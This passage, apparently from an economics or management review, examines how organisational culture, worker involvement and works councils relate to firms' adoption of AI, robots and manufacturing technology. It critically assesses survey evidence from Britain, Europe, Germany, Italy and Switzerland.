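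These findings are hard to place on the control–flexibility axis of the competing values framework, because AI use is associated with practices that seem to belong at opposite ends. KPIs and targets resemble control, particularly the rational culture's concern with goals and productivity, while letting sites decide what to sell resembles flexibility.

Control and flexibility are compatible because a firm can control what its people achieve without controlling how they do it. A hotel group might let each manager try out a booking chatbot, then compare bookings and complaints across hotels every month. Head office can leave the decision to each manager because it can check the results in these figures. Without them, it would have to approve every experiment in advance or take each manager's word for the results. On a culture questionnaire, this hotel group could score high on both control and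 flexibility, but only if respondents rated each separately.

The British results also don't match the prediction that control-minded firms favour robots in particular. If a taste for measurement led firms to automate, KPIs and targets should predict robot adoption, but their coefficients for robots are 0.015 and 0.010, both close to zero. They predict AI adoption instead, where the argument about consistency and precision seemed weaker. A taste for control could still explain this if firms that already monitor their workers closely buy AI to monitor them more, a possibility that Coyle and colleagues mention but don't test.

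Coyle and colleagues also don't test whether measurement and local decisions reinforce each other. They suggest that local experiments may fail to spread without monitoring, which would make the two practices complements. Testing this would require comparing firms that have both practices with firms that have one or neither, as in the inequality above. Their regressions include the two practices as separate variables, which shows that each is associated with AI use when the other is held constant, but not whether a firm gains anything extra from combining them.

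## Employee involvement and worker representation

Coyle and colleagues' results on centralised decisions concern the division of power between headquarters and local managers. Some firms also involve ordinary employees by consulting them before buying new technology, training them well and letting them organise their own work. In much of Europe, workers can also elect representatives, such as a German works council, whom managers must inform and consult. People in a group culture value participation and trust, so these arrangements may offer indirect evidence on whether such a culture predicts automation.

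### Why a say for employees could raise or lower adoption

In the earlier example of a plant with 40 packers, a robot would save $240,000 a year and cost $200,000, including reorganisation. The packers know which boxes arrive crushed and which orders need repacking by hand, and an engineer with that knowledge could install the robot with fewer faults. But the packers may keep quiet if they expect to lose their jobs. Belloc, Burdin and Landini (2023), in *Advanced Technologies and Worker Voice*, argue that worker representatives can help by making it easier to hold managers to a promise to retrain people. Both the information and the training would lower A, the cost of reorganising.

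Bargaining could have the opposite effect. Once the plant has paid for the robot, workers can demand a share of the whole $240,000, not just the $40,000 left after costs. If they win $60,000 a year in higher pay, the plant loses $20,000 a year, and managers who foresee this won't buy the robot. Economists call this problem hold-up. Consultation also takes time and can bring disputes into the open. In Stettes's *Areas of conflict and the role of works councils*, 56 percent of German companies report that introducing new procedures and working methods often leads to conflict at work.

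Representation could also raise adoption by making workers more expensive relative to machines, because representatives may push up wages or make dismissals harder. So if firms with strong representation automate more, the reason may be labour costs rather than trust or cooperation.

### The Institute for the Future of Work's survey

*What drives UK firms to adopt AI and robotics* (Hayton, Rohenkohl and colleagues, 2023) analyses a survey of 1,012 British firms with at least 20 employees. Senior executives answered by telephone or online in early 2023. The survey deliberately oversampled large firms, so 36 percent of the sample had 500 or more employees, compared with 5 percent of the firms on the list it was drawn from.

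About 79 percent of executives said their firm had introduced "AI, robotic or automated equipment" for a physical task in the last three years, and about the same share said it had introduced similar software for a cognitive task. ONS's estimates for 2023 were much lower, at 9 percent for AI and 4 percent for robots. The large firms account for some of this gap, but the wording probably matters more. The survey counts almost any kind of automation as long as it is recent, so a warehouse with a new conveyor belt could truthfully say yes, while a carmaker that had added nothing since installing its robots in 2018 would have to say no.

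To measure involvement, Hayton and colleagues asked executives how far they agreed, from 1 to 5, with 22 statements about managing people. These covered whether the firm treats staff as an investment, informs and consults them about new technology, trains them and gives them discretion. The average score was 3.97, so most executives thought well of their own firm. The executives also rated whether the technology was useful, easy to use and a good fit for the firm. Hayton and colleagues theorise that involvement gives decision-makers a more favourable view of technology, which leads them to adopt it.

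The table converts their estimates into changes in the odds of adoption, holding industry and the other measured traits constant.

| Difference between firms | Physical tasks | Cognitive tasks |
|---|---|---|
| View of the technology 1 point more favourable | 4.7 times the odds | 2.9 times the odds |
| Twice as many employees | +13% | +7% (not significant) |
| Pressure from customers and competitors 1 point higher (scale of 3 to 15) | +20% | +15% (not significant) |
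| Involvement 1 point higher: effect through views of the technology | +48% | +31% |
| Involvement 1 point higher: remaining effect | −30% (not significant) | −25% (not significant) |

Hayton and colleagues conclude from the fourth row that involvement promotes adoption, but the effect in the fifth row almost exactly cancels the one in the fourth. When the two are combined, a firm one point higher on involvement has about 3 percent higher odds of automating physical tasks and 2 percent lower odds of automating cognitive ones. These combined figures are approximate in this kind of model, but they suggest that involvement made almost no difference overall.

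Without controls, employee involvement correlates weakly with adoption (0.21 for physical tasks and 0.16 for cognitive ones). Some of the controls may hide a real effect, for example if firms that listen to their sales staff learn sooner that customers expect them to automate. Alternatively, some executives may agree with most survey statements, which would produce a correlation by itself.

The link between favourable views and adoption is also weaker evidence than it looks, because adopters rated technology they already had, while other executives had to imagine it. A good experience could have produced the favourable view. Hayton and colleagues describe the odds ratio of 4.7 as more than quadrupling the probability of adoption, which is impossible when 79 percent of firms have already adopted. For an average firm, the probability would rise from 79 to about 95 percent.

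Firm size clearly predicted automation only for physical tasks. Hayton and colleagues suggest that software is easier to fit into existing processes, which would lower A for small firms. The estimated effect of size for cognitive tasks is still positive, so it doesn't contradict the Danish finding that larger firms use more AI.

The models do not separate adopters from other firms very well. Guessing that every firm had automated a physical task would be correct for 79 percent of firms, and the full model classifies 84 percent correctly.

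Hayton and colleagues call any causal reading of their data speculative. In a briefing also called *What drives UK firms to adopt AI and robotics*, the Institute for the Future of Work (2023) tells employers that high-involvement practices "will unlock a positive attitude to technology adoption", but the survey doesn't justify that promise.

### Worker representation across Europe

Managers can report whether a workplace has a works council more accurately than whether it listens to its staff. Belloc and colleagues used the 2019 European Company Survey, in which managers at more than 20,000 establishments with at least ten employees reported whether their establishment had a union, works council or similar body. About a quarter had one. Seven percent of establishments used robots, and 45 percent used data analytics, a category much broader than AI that includes any digital tools for analysing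 data to improve production or services.

Establishments with worker representation were 7 percentage points more likely to use robots and 15 points more likely to use data analytics than those without it in the same industry and country. Most of this difference disappeared when Belloc and colleagues also controlled for size, age and ownership. With all their controls, the differences were 1.4 points for robots and 3.8 points for data analytics. Both are statistically significant, and they are evidence against the idea that representation generally discourages adoption.

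Managers also said how much influence the representatives had on particular decisions. The table gives the difference in technology use, in percentage points, compared with establishments without representation.

| Area of influence | Robots: little or no influence | Robots: moderate or great influence | Analytics: little or no influence | Analytics: moderate or great influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
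| Training | +0.9 (n.s.) | +2.9 | +1.3 (n.s.) | +8.0 |
| Work organisation | +1.6 | +2.4 | +0.8 (n.s.) | +8.4 |
| Working time | +0.5 (n.s.) | +3.9 | +1.2 (n.s.) | +8.4 |
| Dismissals | +1.7 | +2.8 | +3.0 | +6.1 |

(n.s. = not significant)

Belloc and colleagues conclude that representatives help firms retrain people and reorganise work. They think a less likely explanation is that representatives make dismissals harder and firms automate in response. However, the pattern for dismissals is similar to the patterns for the other three, so these figures can't easily separate the two explanations. Establishments with recent strikes were not clearly more likely to use either technology, with or without representation, which is better evidence against conflict as the cause.

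Direct involvement predicted the use of data analytics much more strongly than representation did. Among establishments without representation, those where managers regularly met employees to discuss work were 21.5 percentage points more likely to use analytics than those without such meetings, and 3.0 points more likely to use robots. It is unclear whether the meetings or the analytics came first, because analytics gives managers figures to discuss at meetings. Common-source bias is also possible.

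Belloc and colleagues say that meetings account for the link between representation and technology, because the coefficient on representation is no longer significant once they add meetings to the regression. But that coefficient then describes only establishments that hold no meetings. In establishments with regular meetings, representation still goes with about 2.5 points more robot use and 2.9 points more use of analytics, when the relevant coefficients are added together. Sharing information may be part of the explanation, but this test doesn't show that it is the main one.

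### The Italian 15-employee threshold

Workers may organise when they hear that robots are coming, so technology could lead to representation rather than the other way round. To deal with this, Belloc and colleagues studied Italy, where employers with more than 15 employees must accept a representative body if their workers ask for one. They compared about 2,400 firms within five employees of that threshold, using each firm's size in 2015 and its investments from 2015 to 2017.

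Firms above the threshold were 9.3 percentage points more likely to have worker representation and 5.7 points more likely to invest in advanced digital tools, such as big data analytics and virtual reality. There was no clear difference in investment in robots, but few firms this small buy them.

The result for digital tools is doubtful because firms above the threshold are also slightly larger, and larger firms invest more anyway. When Belloc and colleagues allowed investment to rise steadily with size, the difference fell to 1.0 point and was not significant. They prefer the first estimate because a few unusual firms can distort the slope in such a narrow range of sizes.

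The first estimate also implies an implausibly large effect. If the threshold gave representation to 9 more firms in 100 and led 6 more in 100 to invest, representation would have had to change the decision of about six in ten firms that gained it. The difference in the European survey was under 4 percentage points. Italian rules on dismissals and short-time work change at the same threshold, and Belloc and colleagues accept that they can't fully separate the effects of employment protection and representation.

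### Works councils in Germany

In German data, the link between works councils and adoption differs for digital equipment and robots. In the 2016 wave of the IAB panel, managers rated their plant's digital and automation equipment on the same ten-point scale that Benmelech and Zator used. Plants with a works council scored 5.8, compared with 6.1 for otherwise similar plants without one. The gap disappeared in the few plants where every worker had a physically demanding job, perhaps because works councils welcome machines that take over heavy lifting. These ratings are managers' opinions, and managers who are tired of negotiating with a works council might rate their equipment lower.

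*Organized Labor Versus Robots* found that works councils did not hinder robot adoption. Plants with works councils chose higher-quality robots and trained workers more, and their existing staff were less likely to leave or lose their jobs when the plants adopted robots. According to *Technologisation*, a press release from ZEW, the research institute that published the study, robots also raised productivity more in these plants. Hayton and colleagues similarly found that, among firms that had automated, executives at high-involvement firms reported better effects on jobs and job quality. Workers' influence may therefore affect how firms automate more than whether they do.

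The most recent evidence on AI comes from *The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace* (Krzywdzinski and Wotschack, 2026), which surveyed 385 German companies in 2024 and 440 in 2025. All had at least 50 employees and were in industries with particular potential for AI. The share using AI in regular operations rose from 50 to 62 percent. Some of that increase may come from changes in the sample, because AI use rose only slightly in most business areas at the 160 companies surveyed in both years.

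Every company in the survey had a works council, so the figures can't show whether works councils raise or lower AI adoption. They do show that companies with works councils adopt AI. The number of companies with a formal agreement specifically about AI between management and the works council rose from 4 to 31, which suggests that many works councils are negotiating terms for AI rather than trying to keep it out.

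In the Danish surveys, Pulito and colleagues found that the share of a firm's workers who belonged to a union did not systematically predict adoption either. Membership is a poor measure of workers' influence, though, since a firm can have many union members whom its managers never consult.

### Involvement practices and group culture

An involvement practice can look the same in firms whose people hold different values, as can the management practices in the ONS score. Suppose two breweries both report that they consult staff before buying equipment. In one, managers change the order for a canning line after a fitter points out that nobody could reach the valves to clean them. In the other, managers have already signed the contract and hold the meeting because they have to. Only the first brewery seems to have a group culture, but both would give the same answer to a question about consultation.

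Worker representation is an especially poor proxy for group culture. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack found that some companies regularly give their works council a substantive role, while others don't and end up in disputes over how long AI trials may run or how the software monitors performance. Both kinds of company have the same institution under the law. Workers may even set up a works council because they don't trust their managers.

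Hayton and colleagues' involvement score is closer to group culture, because it includes the statement "We have a very cooperative and trustful climate." But the score also includes spending on training, which a firm with a rational culture might increase simply to raise output, and employees' freedom to use their initiative, which people in a developmental culture also value.

One executive's answers also can't show that a value is shared. In the German AI survey, managers and works council members gave similar answers on average about how AI affected employment and skills, but those in the same company often disagreed. If they disagree about effects that visible, employees may also disagree with an executive who describes the firm as trusting.

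Firms with a group culture probably consult and train their staff more than other firms do, so these practices are some indication of group culture. But none of these studies measured both the practices and the culture, so they don't show how closely the two are related. The near-zero overall result for involvement in Britain is therefore only weak evidence that group culture has no effect on adoption. A direct test requires asking about the culture itself, as Wiese and colleagues did with Swiss employers.

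## Earlier factory automation: where the control-or-flexibility question came from

In the 1980s many manufacturers bought a new generation of computer-controlled equipment, which researchers call advanced manufacturing technology. It includes machine tools, robots, automatic systems for moving materials around a plant, and software for designing parts and planning supplies. The most ambitious manufacturers tried to link all of these into one system.

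Older automation was efficient but rigid. A line built to drill one model of engine block did it quickly and cheaply, but a new engine could require a new line. With programmable machines, a plant could in principle switch products by loading a different program. *Advanced manufacturing technology* (1998), a conference paper based on a survey of 470 manufacturing managers, describes the machines as attractive because they combined the efficiency of traditional automation with the flexibility to make custom products. But it adds that firms often failed to get the benefits they expected.

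### Similar machines, different results

Some plants became more productive with the new equipment, some became better at switching products, some did both, and some gained nothing. Losonci and Jenei's Hungarian review of research on culture and production from the early 2010s, *Szervezeti kultúra kutatások a termelési folyamatok szervezésében*, cites an estimate that only 25 to 50 percent of installations since the 1970s had met expectations.

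Since plants could buy much the same machines, researchers looked for the explanation in how people used them. *Infrastructure and flexible manufacturing technology*, a set of six case studies from the mid-1990s, examined what operators were allowed to do, how plants planned production and how well the technology fitted the rest of the organisation. The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council's *People and Technology in the Workplace* (1991) listed culture as one of six categories of obstacle in American manufacturing, alongside technology, skills, procedures, structure and strategy.

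### Zammuto and O'Connor's argument

In *Gaining advanced manufacturing technologies' benefits*, a theoretical paper with no data of its own, Zammuto and O'Connor (1992) argued that the values of people in an organisation shape how they structure its work, and that this structure affects what they gain from the machines. They described these cultural values using the control–flexibility axis of the competing values framework, which has hierarchical and rational cultures at the control end.

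If a computer-controlled machine in a control-oriented plant stops because a casting is slightly too thick, the operator calls a technician, since only technicians may change the program. Managers have moved such decisions up to specialists, who have the expertise and information, because a fault in an integrated system can spread well beyond one machine. The technology does the routine work, so the plant needs fewer operators, and they need less skill.

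A flexibility-oriented plant trains its operators to find and fix faults on the spot, and organises work around the flow of production rather than around separate departments. This arrangement costs more because the plant must pay for training, higher wages and the reorganisation itself.

The control-oriented plant can still become more productive, as long as it makes the same things every day. But a plant that changes products every day also meets new problems every day, and they pile up if only a few specialists may solve them. Zammuto and O'Connor therefore expected the two kinds of organisation to get different results, which Losonci and Jenei set out in detail:

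| | Control-oriented organisation | Flexibility-oriented organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Possible benefits | Higher productivity | Higher productivity, alone or with more flexible production |
| Risk of failure | High: failure is more likely than a productivity gain | Lower |
| Wait for benefits | Longer | Shorter |
| Cost of getting more flexible production | Much higher | Lower |

Organisations in the middle of the axis could get any of these results, but Zammuto and O'Connor thought improvement more likely than failure. They also thought a control-oriented firm could reduce its risk by making its culture and structure more flexible before the machines arrived.

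In terms of the decision rule, Zammuto and O'Connor argued that control-oriented firms face a higher A, the cost of reorganising, and often a lower s, the saving per worker. Their argument does not predict which firms will buy the equipment, because managers decide based on the saving they expect. Control-oriented firms could be the most eager to buy, as the newer prediction about such firms and robots implies, and still be the most disappointed with the results.

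### A test on 97 plants

McDermott and Stock (1999), in *Organizational culture and advanced manufacturing technology implementation*, surveyed managers at 97 manufacturing plants in 11 industries. The managers described their plant's culture on a competing values questionnaire, which allowed a plant to score high on both control and flexibility. They also rated four outcomes of introducing advanced manufacturing technology: operational benefits, organisational benefits, satisfaction and competitive success. McDermott and Stock then used regressions to relate the culture scores to the outcomes.

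Losonci and Jenei report the results for three of the four outcomes. No culture type was significantly related to operational or organisational benefits. Competitive success was higher in plants with a more rational culture and lower in those with a more group or hierarchical culture, while developmental culture made no clear difference. The abstract of the 1999 paper says that culture is significantly related to implementation outcomes, which somewhat overstates these results.

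The results don't fit Zammuto and O'Connor's argument well. Rational and hierarchical cultures are both control-oriented, yet rational culture was associated with more competitive success and hierarchical culture with less. The results fit the framework's other axis, inward-looking versus outward-looking, better, since both cultures associated with less success are inward-looking.

They don't refute the argument either. With 97 plants, a correlation has to be at least about 0.2 to be statistically significant, so the study would miss a true correlation of that size about half the time. McDermott and Stock also didn't test the predictions about how long the benefits take or what they cost. Losonci and Jenei wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody had tested Zammuto and O'Connor's hypotheses.

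The link with competitive success may also have other explanations. Success against rivals depends on prices, products and luck as well as machinery, so it is the outcome least directly tied to the technology. Common-source bias could also contribute, because a manager who describes the plant as competitive may be inclined to say that it is beating its competitors.

A follow-up, *Organizational and strategic predictors of manufacturing technology implementation success* (Stock and McDermott, 2001), added each plant's operations strategy to the comparison. Both culture and strategy were significantly related to success, but the relationships differed by type of outcome. The choice of outcome matters because a plant can cut its costs with new machines and still lose customers.

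### Flexible values and strict procedures

Khazanchi, Lewis and Boyer (2007), in *Innovation-supportive culture*, asked managers and machine operators separately about values. They chose companies that already used advanced manufacturing technology. Their results, as Losonci and Jenei summarise them, only partly support the idea that flexibility and control values each improve a plant's performance. Flexibility values mattered, but control values had a less direct role. Khazanchi and colleagues suggest that control values make flexibility workable, because managers who have set explicit goals can trust workers with more responsibility.

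Performance also improved more after the technology arrived in plants where managers and operators gave similar answers about how much their plant valued flexibility, even if both rated it low. Agreement about control was not associated with greater improvement. This is probably because a plant can enforce control through written procedures, whatever people think of them, but can't order anyone to be creative. For example, an operator who remembers a colleague being told off for experimenting will probably leave the settings alone, even if the manager believes that the plant welcomes experiments.

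The oddest finding is that plants performed best when they valued flexibility highly but gave operators little discretion. Khazanchi and colleagues think that operators in these plants may use their judgement later or away from the machines. For example, a plant might forbid anyone to alter a program during a shift but hold a weekly meeting where operators propose changes for the engineers to test. If this is right, Zammuto and O'Connor were right to stress flexible values but tied them too closely to operators' discretion on the shop floor.

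More recent research on management methods also favours a mixture of culture types. *Moderation of OM practice effectiveness by organizational culture profile* (Bortolotti, Boscari and colleagues, 2024) compared plants dominated by one culture type with plants where opposing types, such as hierarchical and developmental, were about equally strong. It used answers from more than 7,000 people at 330 plants in 15 countries.

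Bortolotti and colleagues found that methods for improving efficiency, such as preventive maintenance and faster machine set-ups, worked better in plants with the mixed culture, while methods aimed at innovation worked better where developmental culture dominated. They studied methods rather than machines, so their results apply to robots only by analogy, but they give reason to doubt that one end of the control–flexibility axis is best for everything.

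### Predicting success is not predicting adoption

The studies of advanced manufacturing technology described here all examined plants that already had the equipment. They can show which cultures go with success after adoption, but they can't show which cultures go with adoption. An invented example shows how far apart the two can be:

| | Control-minded plants | Flexible plants |
|---|---|---|
| All plants | 100 | 100 |
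| Plants that bought robots | 40 | 20 |
| Buyers that met their goals | 10 (25% of buyers) | 12 (60% of buyers) |

A researcher who surveyed only the 60 buyers would correctly find that flexible plants succeed more often. But the researcher would be wrong to conclude that flexible plants are more likely to automate, since in this example they are half as likely. The researcher couldn't detect this mistake from the sample, because it leaves out the 140 plants without robots.

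Studying only plants that bought robots can also distort comparisons of how well the robots worked out. Suppose managers in flexible plants dislike replacing people and buy a robot only if they expect it to save twice what it costs, while control-minded managers buy whenever they expect to break even. Robots in the flexible plants would then meet their managers' goals more often, even if both groups ran the machines equally well. The difference would come from which projects the managers chose, so loosening its culture would not help a control-minded plant run its robots better.

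A culture that makes automation succeed should also make firms more likely to adopt it if managers can foresee the results, because they would then expect a higher saving. But the disappointments of the 1980s and 1990s suggest that many managers could not. Their foresight may have improved since, as firms can now see how similar machines worked out for others.

Timing is a further problem. *Advanced Manufacturing Technology and Organization Structure*, a large-sample study from 1992, notes that numerous case studies had found changes in organisational structure, such as how far managers centralise decisions, when firms introduced the technology. The direction of the change differed between studies, but a change in either direction creates a risk of reverse causation if a researcher measures an organisation only after the machines arrive. Structure is easier to change than culture, but Zammuto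 and O'Connor's argument depends on both.

The findings about the equipment itself are now mostly of historical interest, since computer-controlled machine tools are no longer new to most of the firms that need them. If organisation matters most while a technology is unfamiliar, as Coyle and colleagues suggest for AI, the old studies may be more relevant to AI today than to an ordinary welding robot.

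### Culture and the use of new methods

Research on quality management is a little closer to the question of adoption, because it covers which methods plants use rather than how well the methods work. Zu and colleagues (2010), whose study Losonci and Jenei also review, surveyed 226 American manufacturers about ten practices, including process management, working with suppliers and the measurement routines of Six Sigma, a programme for reducing defects. Rational culture was significantly associated with nine of the ten practices, group culture with seven, developmental culture with one and hierarchical culture with none.

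The two control-oriented cultures came out at opposite ends, and their associations also ran in opposite directions in the 97 plants, so it is hard to make a single prediction for all "control-oriented firms". People who want to hit targets may welcome a new method that people who want stability would rather avoid. Combining the two cultures into one control score could therefore hide a real association between each culture and the outcome. These results are again about management methods, though, and a method for measuring defects obviously suits a culture that values goals.

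The best summary of the evidence on culture and innovation in general is *Organizational Culture and Innovation* (Büschgens, Bausch and Balkin, 2013), a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 43 studies covering 6,341 organisations. Developmental culture had the clearest link with innovation. Group and rational cultures were somewhat compatible with innovation, while hierarchical culture was less common in innovative organisations.

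This supports the prediction that innovation-minded firms adopt more new technology of every kind, but only indirectly, because many kinds of innovation don't involve automation. A firm that invents a new yoghurt, for example, is innovative even if its workers pack it by hand. Büschgens and colleagues checked whether the results differed between organisations that adopt innovations and those that generate them, and found only weak evidence of a difference. That makes it slightly safer to apply the results to adoption, but it doesn't show that the link is equally strong for robots, which are both an innovation and a means of control.

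The direction of cause is uncertain here too. Büschgens and colleagues describe managers who want innovation and therefore establish a developmental culture. If so, the same strategy could lead to both the culture and the new technology, and changing the culture without changing the strategy might achieve little.

Tortorella, Prashar and colleagues (2024), in *Organizational culture and Industry 4.0 design principles*, applied the competing values framework to more recent technology. They asked 153 middle and senior managers in Brazil and India about their companies' culture and how far they had adopted the design principles of Industry 4.0, a label for linking machines, software and data in production. Their survey measured the extent of adoption rather than its success, which is closer to the question of who automates. But all the managers worked for manufacturers that were already implementing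 Industry 4.0, so their answers can't show whether culture influenced the decision to start.

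## The Swiss Employer Survey: a direct test of whether culture types predict AI and robots

Wiese and colleagues surveyed Swiss managers about culture and technology, including managers whose firms had not started to adopt Industry 4.0. Their data can therefore show which cultures go with adoption, unlike data from adopters alone. They found that firms with an innovation-minded culture used more technologies than other firms. They did not find that control-minded firms were more likely to use AI or robots, but with only about 50 robot users in the sample, they could easily have missed a large difference.

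### The two hypotheses

The first hypothesis is that developmental culture has the strongest link with the number of technologies a firm uses, because innovation is central only to that type. Wiese and colleagues sum up each of the other three types with a different idea: participation creates commitment (group), control creates efficiency (hierarchical) and competition creates productivity (rational).

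The second hypothesis is that firms with a hierarchical or rational culture are more likely than other firms to use automation technologies such as AI and robots, because they value control and productivity and are more willing to replace workers.

### Who answered the survey

The Swiss Federal Statistical Office supplied the addresses of 10,000 establishments with at least ten employees, outside farming, mining and public administration. It deliberately included a larger share of big establishments than the economy has. The researchers wrote to each one up to twice, hoping for a response rate of around 20 percent, and got about 6 percent. *Digital technologies and performance incentives* (Lehmann and Beckmann, 2024), a companion paper based on the same survey, reports these rates and attributes the shortfall to the pandemic, which was at its height. Many of the replies were very incomplete,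 and the culture study uses 322 of them, or 3.2 percent of the establishments contacted.

To get more data, the researchers collected member firms' contact details from the websites of employer and industry associations, partly by web scraping, and emailed the firms. This added 176 establishments, for a total of 498. Each answered once, for either 2020 or 2022.

Lehmann and Beckmann checked whether the two groups were comparable. The groups differed by only a few percentage points on most traits, though the web-scraped establishments were somewhat smaller. Adoption rates were also close to those in other Swiss surveys. For example, after weighting, 8 percent of establishments used robotics, compared with 9 or 10 percent for industrial robots in two other surveys. Wiese and colleagues conclude that there is no reason to doubt that the data are representative.

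A survey can measure adoption rates accurately and still get the link between culture and adoption wrong. Suppose managers fill in a long form about digital transformation only if their firm has a lot of new technology or they enjoy talking about innovation. Among the firms that reply, those without an innovative culture will then tend to have a lot of technology, which makes the link look weaker than it is. Other patterns of non-response could make it look stronger.

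The data contain a hint of this kind of selection. Lehmann and Beckmann (2024), in *Digital Transformation in Switzerland*, report that almost 60 percent of establishments rated their technology above that of their direct competitors, and less than 8 percent rated it below. They interpret this as overconfidence, and call it mathematically impossible for 60 percent to be above average. But 60 percent of respondents could be above average if firms with up-to-date technology were more willing to answer, since the competitors they had in mind may not have replied.

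### From seven answers to four culture types

One representative of each establishment rated seven aspects of its culture from 1 (unimportant) to 5 (important). Wiese and colleagues assigned two aspects to each culture type, except developmental culture, which has one.

They then standardised each answer by subtracting the sample average and dividing by the standard deviation, so +1 means one standard deviation above the average firm. The table shows this calculation for an invented cheese maker, using the real questions but made-up answers, averages and standard deviations.

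| Culture type | What the manager rated | Answer | Average (standard deviation) | Standardised answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group | Organising work for teams rather than individuals | 4 | 3.8 (0.8) | +0.25 |
| Group | Considering how decisions affect employees | 4 | 4.1 (0.7) | −0.14 |
| Rational | Focusing on results rather than how people achieve them | 4 | 3.7 (0.8) | +0.38 |
| Rational | Aggressive, competitive employees rather than cooperative ones | 2 | 2.6 (1.0) | −0.60 |
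| Hierarchical | Keeping to the status quo | 3 | 2.9 (0.9) | +0.11 |
| Hierarchical | Accuracy and attention to detail | 5 | 4.2 (0.7) | +1.14 |
| Developmental | Encouraging employees to innovate and take risks | 3 | 3.4 (0.9) | −0.44 |

The standardised answers add up to +0.11 for group culture, −0.22 for rational, +1.25 for hierarchical and −0.44 for developmental. Wiese and colleagues standardise these totals again, which changes the scale but not the sign, and call a culture strong if its total is above zero. The cheese maker is therefore strong in group and hierarchical culture and weak in the other two.

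"Strong" here means stronger than in the average firm that replied. The cheese maker came out below average even though its manager gave it 4 out of 5 for considering employees. A firm can also be strong in all four types, because managers rated each statement separately.

Reducing each score to strong or weak loses information. The cheese maker's group culture, at +0.11, counts the same as that of a firm at +2. If the manager had given teamwork a 3 instead of a 4, the cheese maker's group culture would have counted as weak.

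Some of the questions also fit the framework loosely. Rational culture is supposed to be outward-looking, but the question about competition seems to be about how employees treat each other. The only question for developmental culture combines innovation with risk-taking, although a maker of heart valves might encourage innovation and forbid risk-taking.

### Fourteen technologies and two ways to add them up

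Managers also said whether their establishment used each of 14 technologies. Six are familiar office tools: groupware such as Microsoft Teams, cloud computing, enterprise resource planning (software that manages orders, stock and accounts in one system), document management, customer relationship management and management information systems. The other eight are AI and big data, machines controlled over the internet (cyber-physical systems), the Internet of Things (connected sensors and tags), virtual boardrooms, robotics, 3D printing, virtual or augmented reality, and blockchain.

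The two items that matter most for the second hypothesis are both broad. The AI item, as listed in Lehmann and Beckmann's descriptive paper, reads "software or algorithms for IT-based process optimization", with AI and big data analytics as examples. A haulier with route-planning software could answer yes. In the weighted data, 29 percent of establishments answered yes. In another Swiss survey, which had separate questions on AI and big data, 10 percent reported using AI and 23 percent big data. Many of the establishments counted as AI users may therefore only have been analysing data. The answers also date from 2020 or 2022, so they are very little evidence about generative AI.

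The robotics item covers automated transport and production systems, and its examples include drones. A roofing firm that photographs gutters with a drone would therefore count as using robotics, although this use has little to do with the argument about control. In manufacturing, 21 percent of establishments reported robotics, compared with 5.5 percent in services.

Wiese and colleagues measure overall use in two ways. One is the number of technologies an establishment uses, from 0 to 14. Establishments most commonly used four, and fewer than 4 percent used none.

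The other is an index, for which they standardise each yes-or-no answer, add up the 14 results and standardise the sum. This gives rare technologies more weight. If a share p of establishments uses a technology, adopting it raises the sum by

1 / √(p × (1 − p))

The figure is 2.1 for cloud computing, which about 63 percent of firms used, and 10 for blockchain, which about 1 percent used. Adopting blockchain therefore raises a firm's index nearly five times as much as adopting cloud computing. That difference is hard to justify, so the plain count seems the better measure, though it is reassuring when the two agree.

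### What the regressions hold constant

Wiese and colleagues put all four culture indicators into the same regression. The coefficient for hierarchical culture therefore compares firms that are strong and weak in it but alike on the other three types. They also control for:

- the manager's rating of how up to date the firm's technology is
- size in three classes, and manufacturing or services
- the shares of high-skilled and medium-skilled employees
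- whether founders or owners run the firm, or paid managers
- recent expansion, sales of business units and outsourcing
- the number of competitors, and the region
- legal form, employee representation, and whether the firm is part of a larger organisation

The list of controls is long, but the control for industry is very coarse. It has only two categories, so software houses and hauliers both count as services, although the Danish surveys found very different rates of AI use in those two industries. If software houses also encourage innovation more than hauliers do, developmental culture will seem to predict AI even if it makes no difference within either industry. When Lehmann and Beckmann used 16 industries instead of two in their paper on incentives, their estimates became somewhat smaller but remained significant. The size classes are also coarse, since firms with 12 and 48 employees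 both count as "small".

Lehmann and Beckmann also controlled for the date of the survey, which Wiese and colleagues do not list among their controls. Firms bought a lot of software for remote work during the pandemic, so a firm that answered in 2022 could have more technologies than a similar one that answered in 2020.

A different problem affects the regressions for single technologies. There Wiese and colleagues also hold constant the use of the other 13. Their reason is that firms usually adopt these technologies together, as parts of one production system. But if culture influences the whole package, this control can hide its effect on each part. Suppose that a control-minded culture leads firms to connect their machines to the internet, and that connected machines make robots easier to add:

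| | Control-minded firms | Flexible firms |
|---|---|---|
| Connected machines | 18 of 60 use robots (30%) | 6 of 20 use robots (30%) |
| No connected machines | 2 of 40 use robots (5%) | 4 of 80 use robots (5%) |
| All firms | 20 of 100 use robots (20%) | 10 of 100 use robots (10%) |

In this invented example, culture doubles the use of robots by leading firms to connect their machines. A regression that holds connected machines constant would still show no effect of culture, because culture makes no difference among firms with the same machines. If the control were firm size instead, the same pattern would usually mean that culture was irrelevant, because culture is less likely to have made the firm large.

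Controlling for the other 13 technologies does suit the narrower question of whether control-minded firms use robots more than their general use of technology would predict, which is one reasonable reading of the second hypothesis. Estimates without that control would also help answer the simpler question of whether control-minded firms automate more.

### Innovation-minded firms use more technology

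Without any controls, establishments with a strong developmental culture used about 5.5 technologies on average, and those with a weak one about 4.2. For rational and hierarchical culture the differences were small. The regressions give a similar picture:

| Strong culture of this type | Difference on the index, in standard deviations (standard error) | Difference in the number of technologies |
|---|---|---|
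| Developmental | +0.308 (0.134) | +14% |
| Rational | +0.097 (0.079) | +5% (not significant) |
| Group | +0.036 (0.073) | +3% (not significant) |
| Hierarchical | −0.135 (0.076), significant only at the 10 percent level | −6% (not significant) |

Developmental culture is the only type with a clear positive link to both measures. It is associated with having 14 percent more technologies, which is about 0.6 of a technology for a firm with 4.2. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from less than 1 percent to 30 percent, so the link could be substantial or close to zero.

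The controls cut the difference from about 31 percent to 14 percent. Some of that drop is appropriate, since larger firms use more technology whatever their culture. But the manager's rating of the firm's technology is a doubtful control, because it partly measures the outcome. Lehmann and Beckmann found that nearly 75 percent of establishments with many technologies rated their technology above average, compared with just over 40 percent of those with few. Controlling for the rating may therefore hide part of culture's effect, while controlling only coarsely for industry may exaggerate it. We can't tell from the published estimates which error is larger.

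The standard error for developmental culture is also almost twice as large as for the other types, most likely because few firms fell on one side of the cutoff between strong and weak. If so, the main finding depends on a small group of firms.

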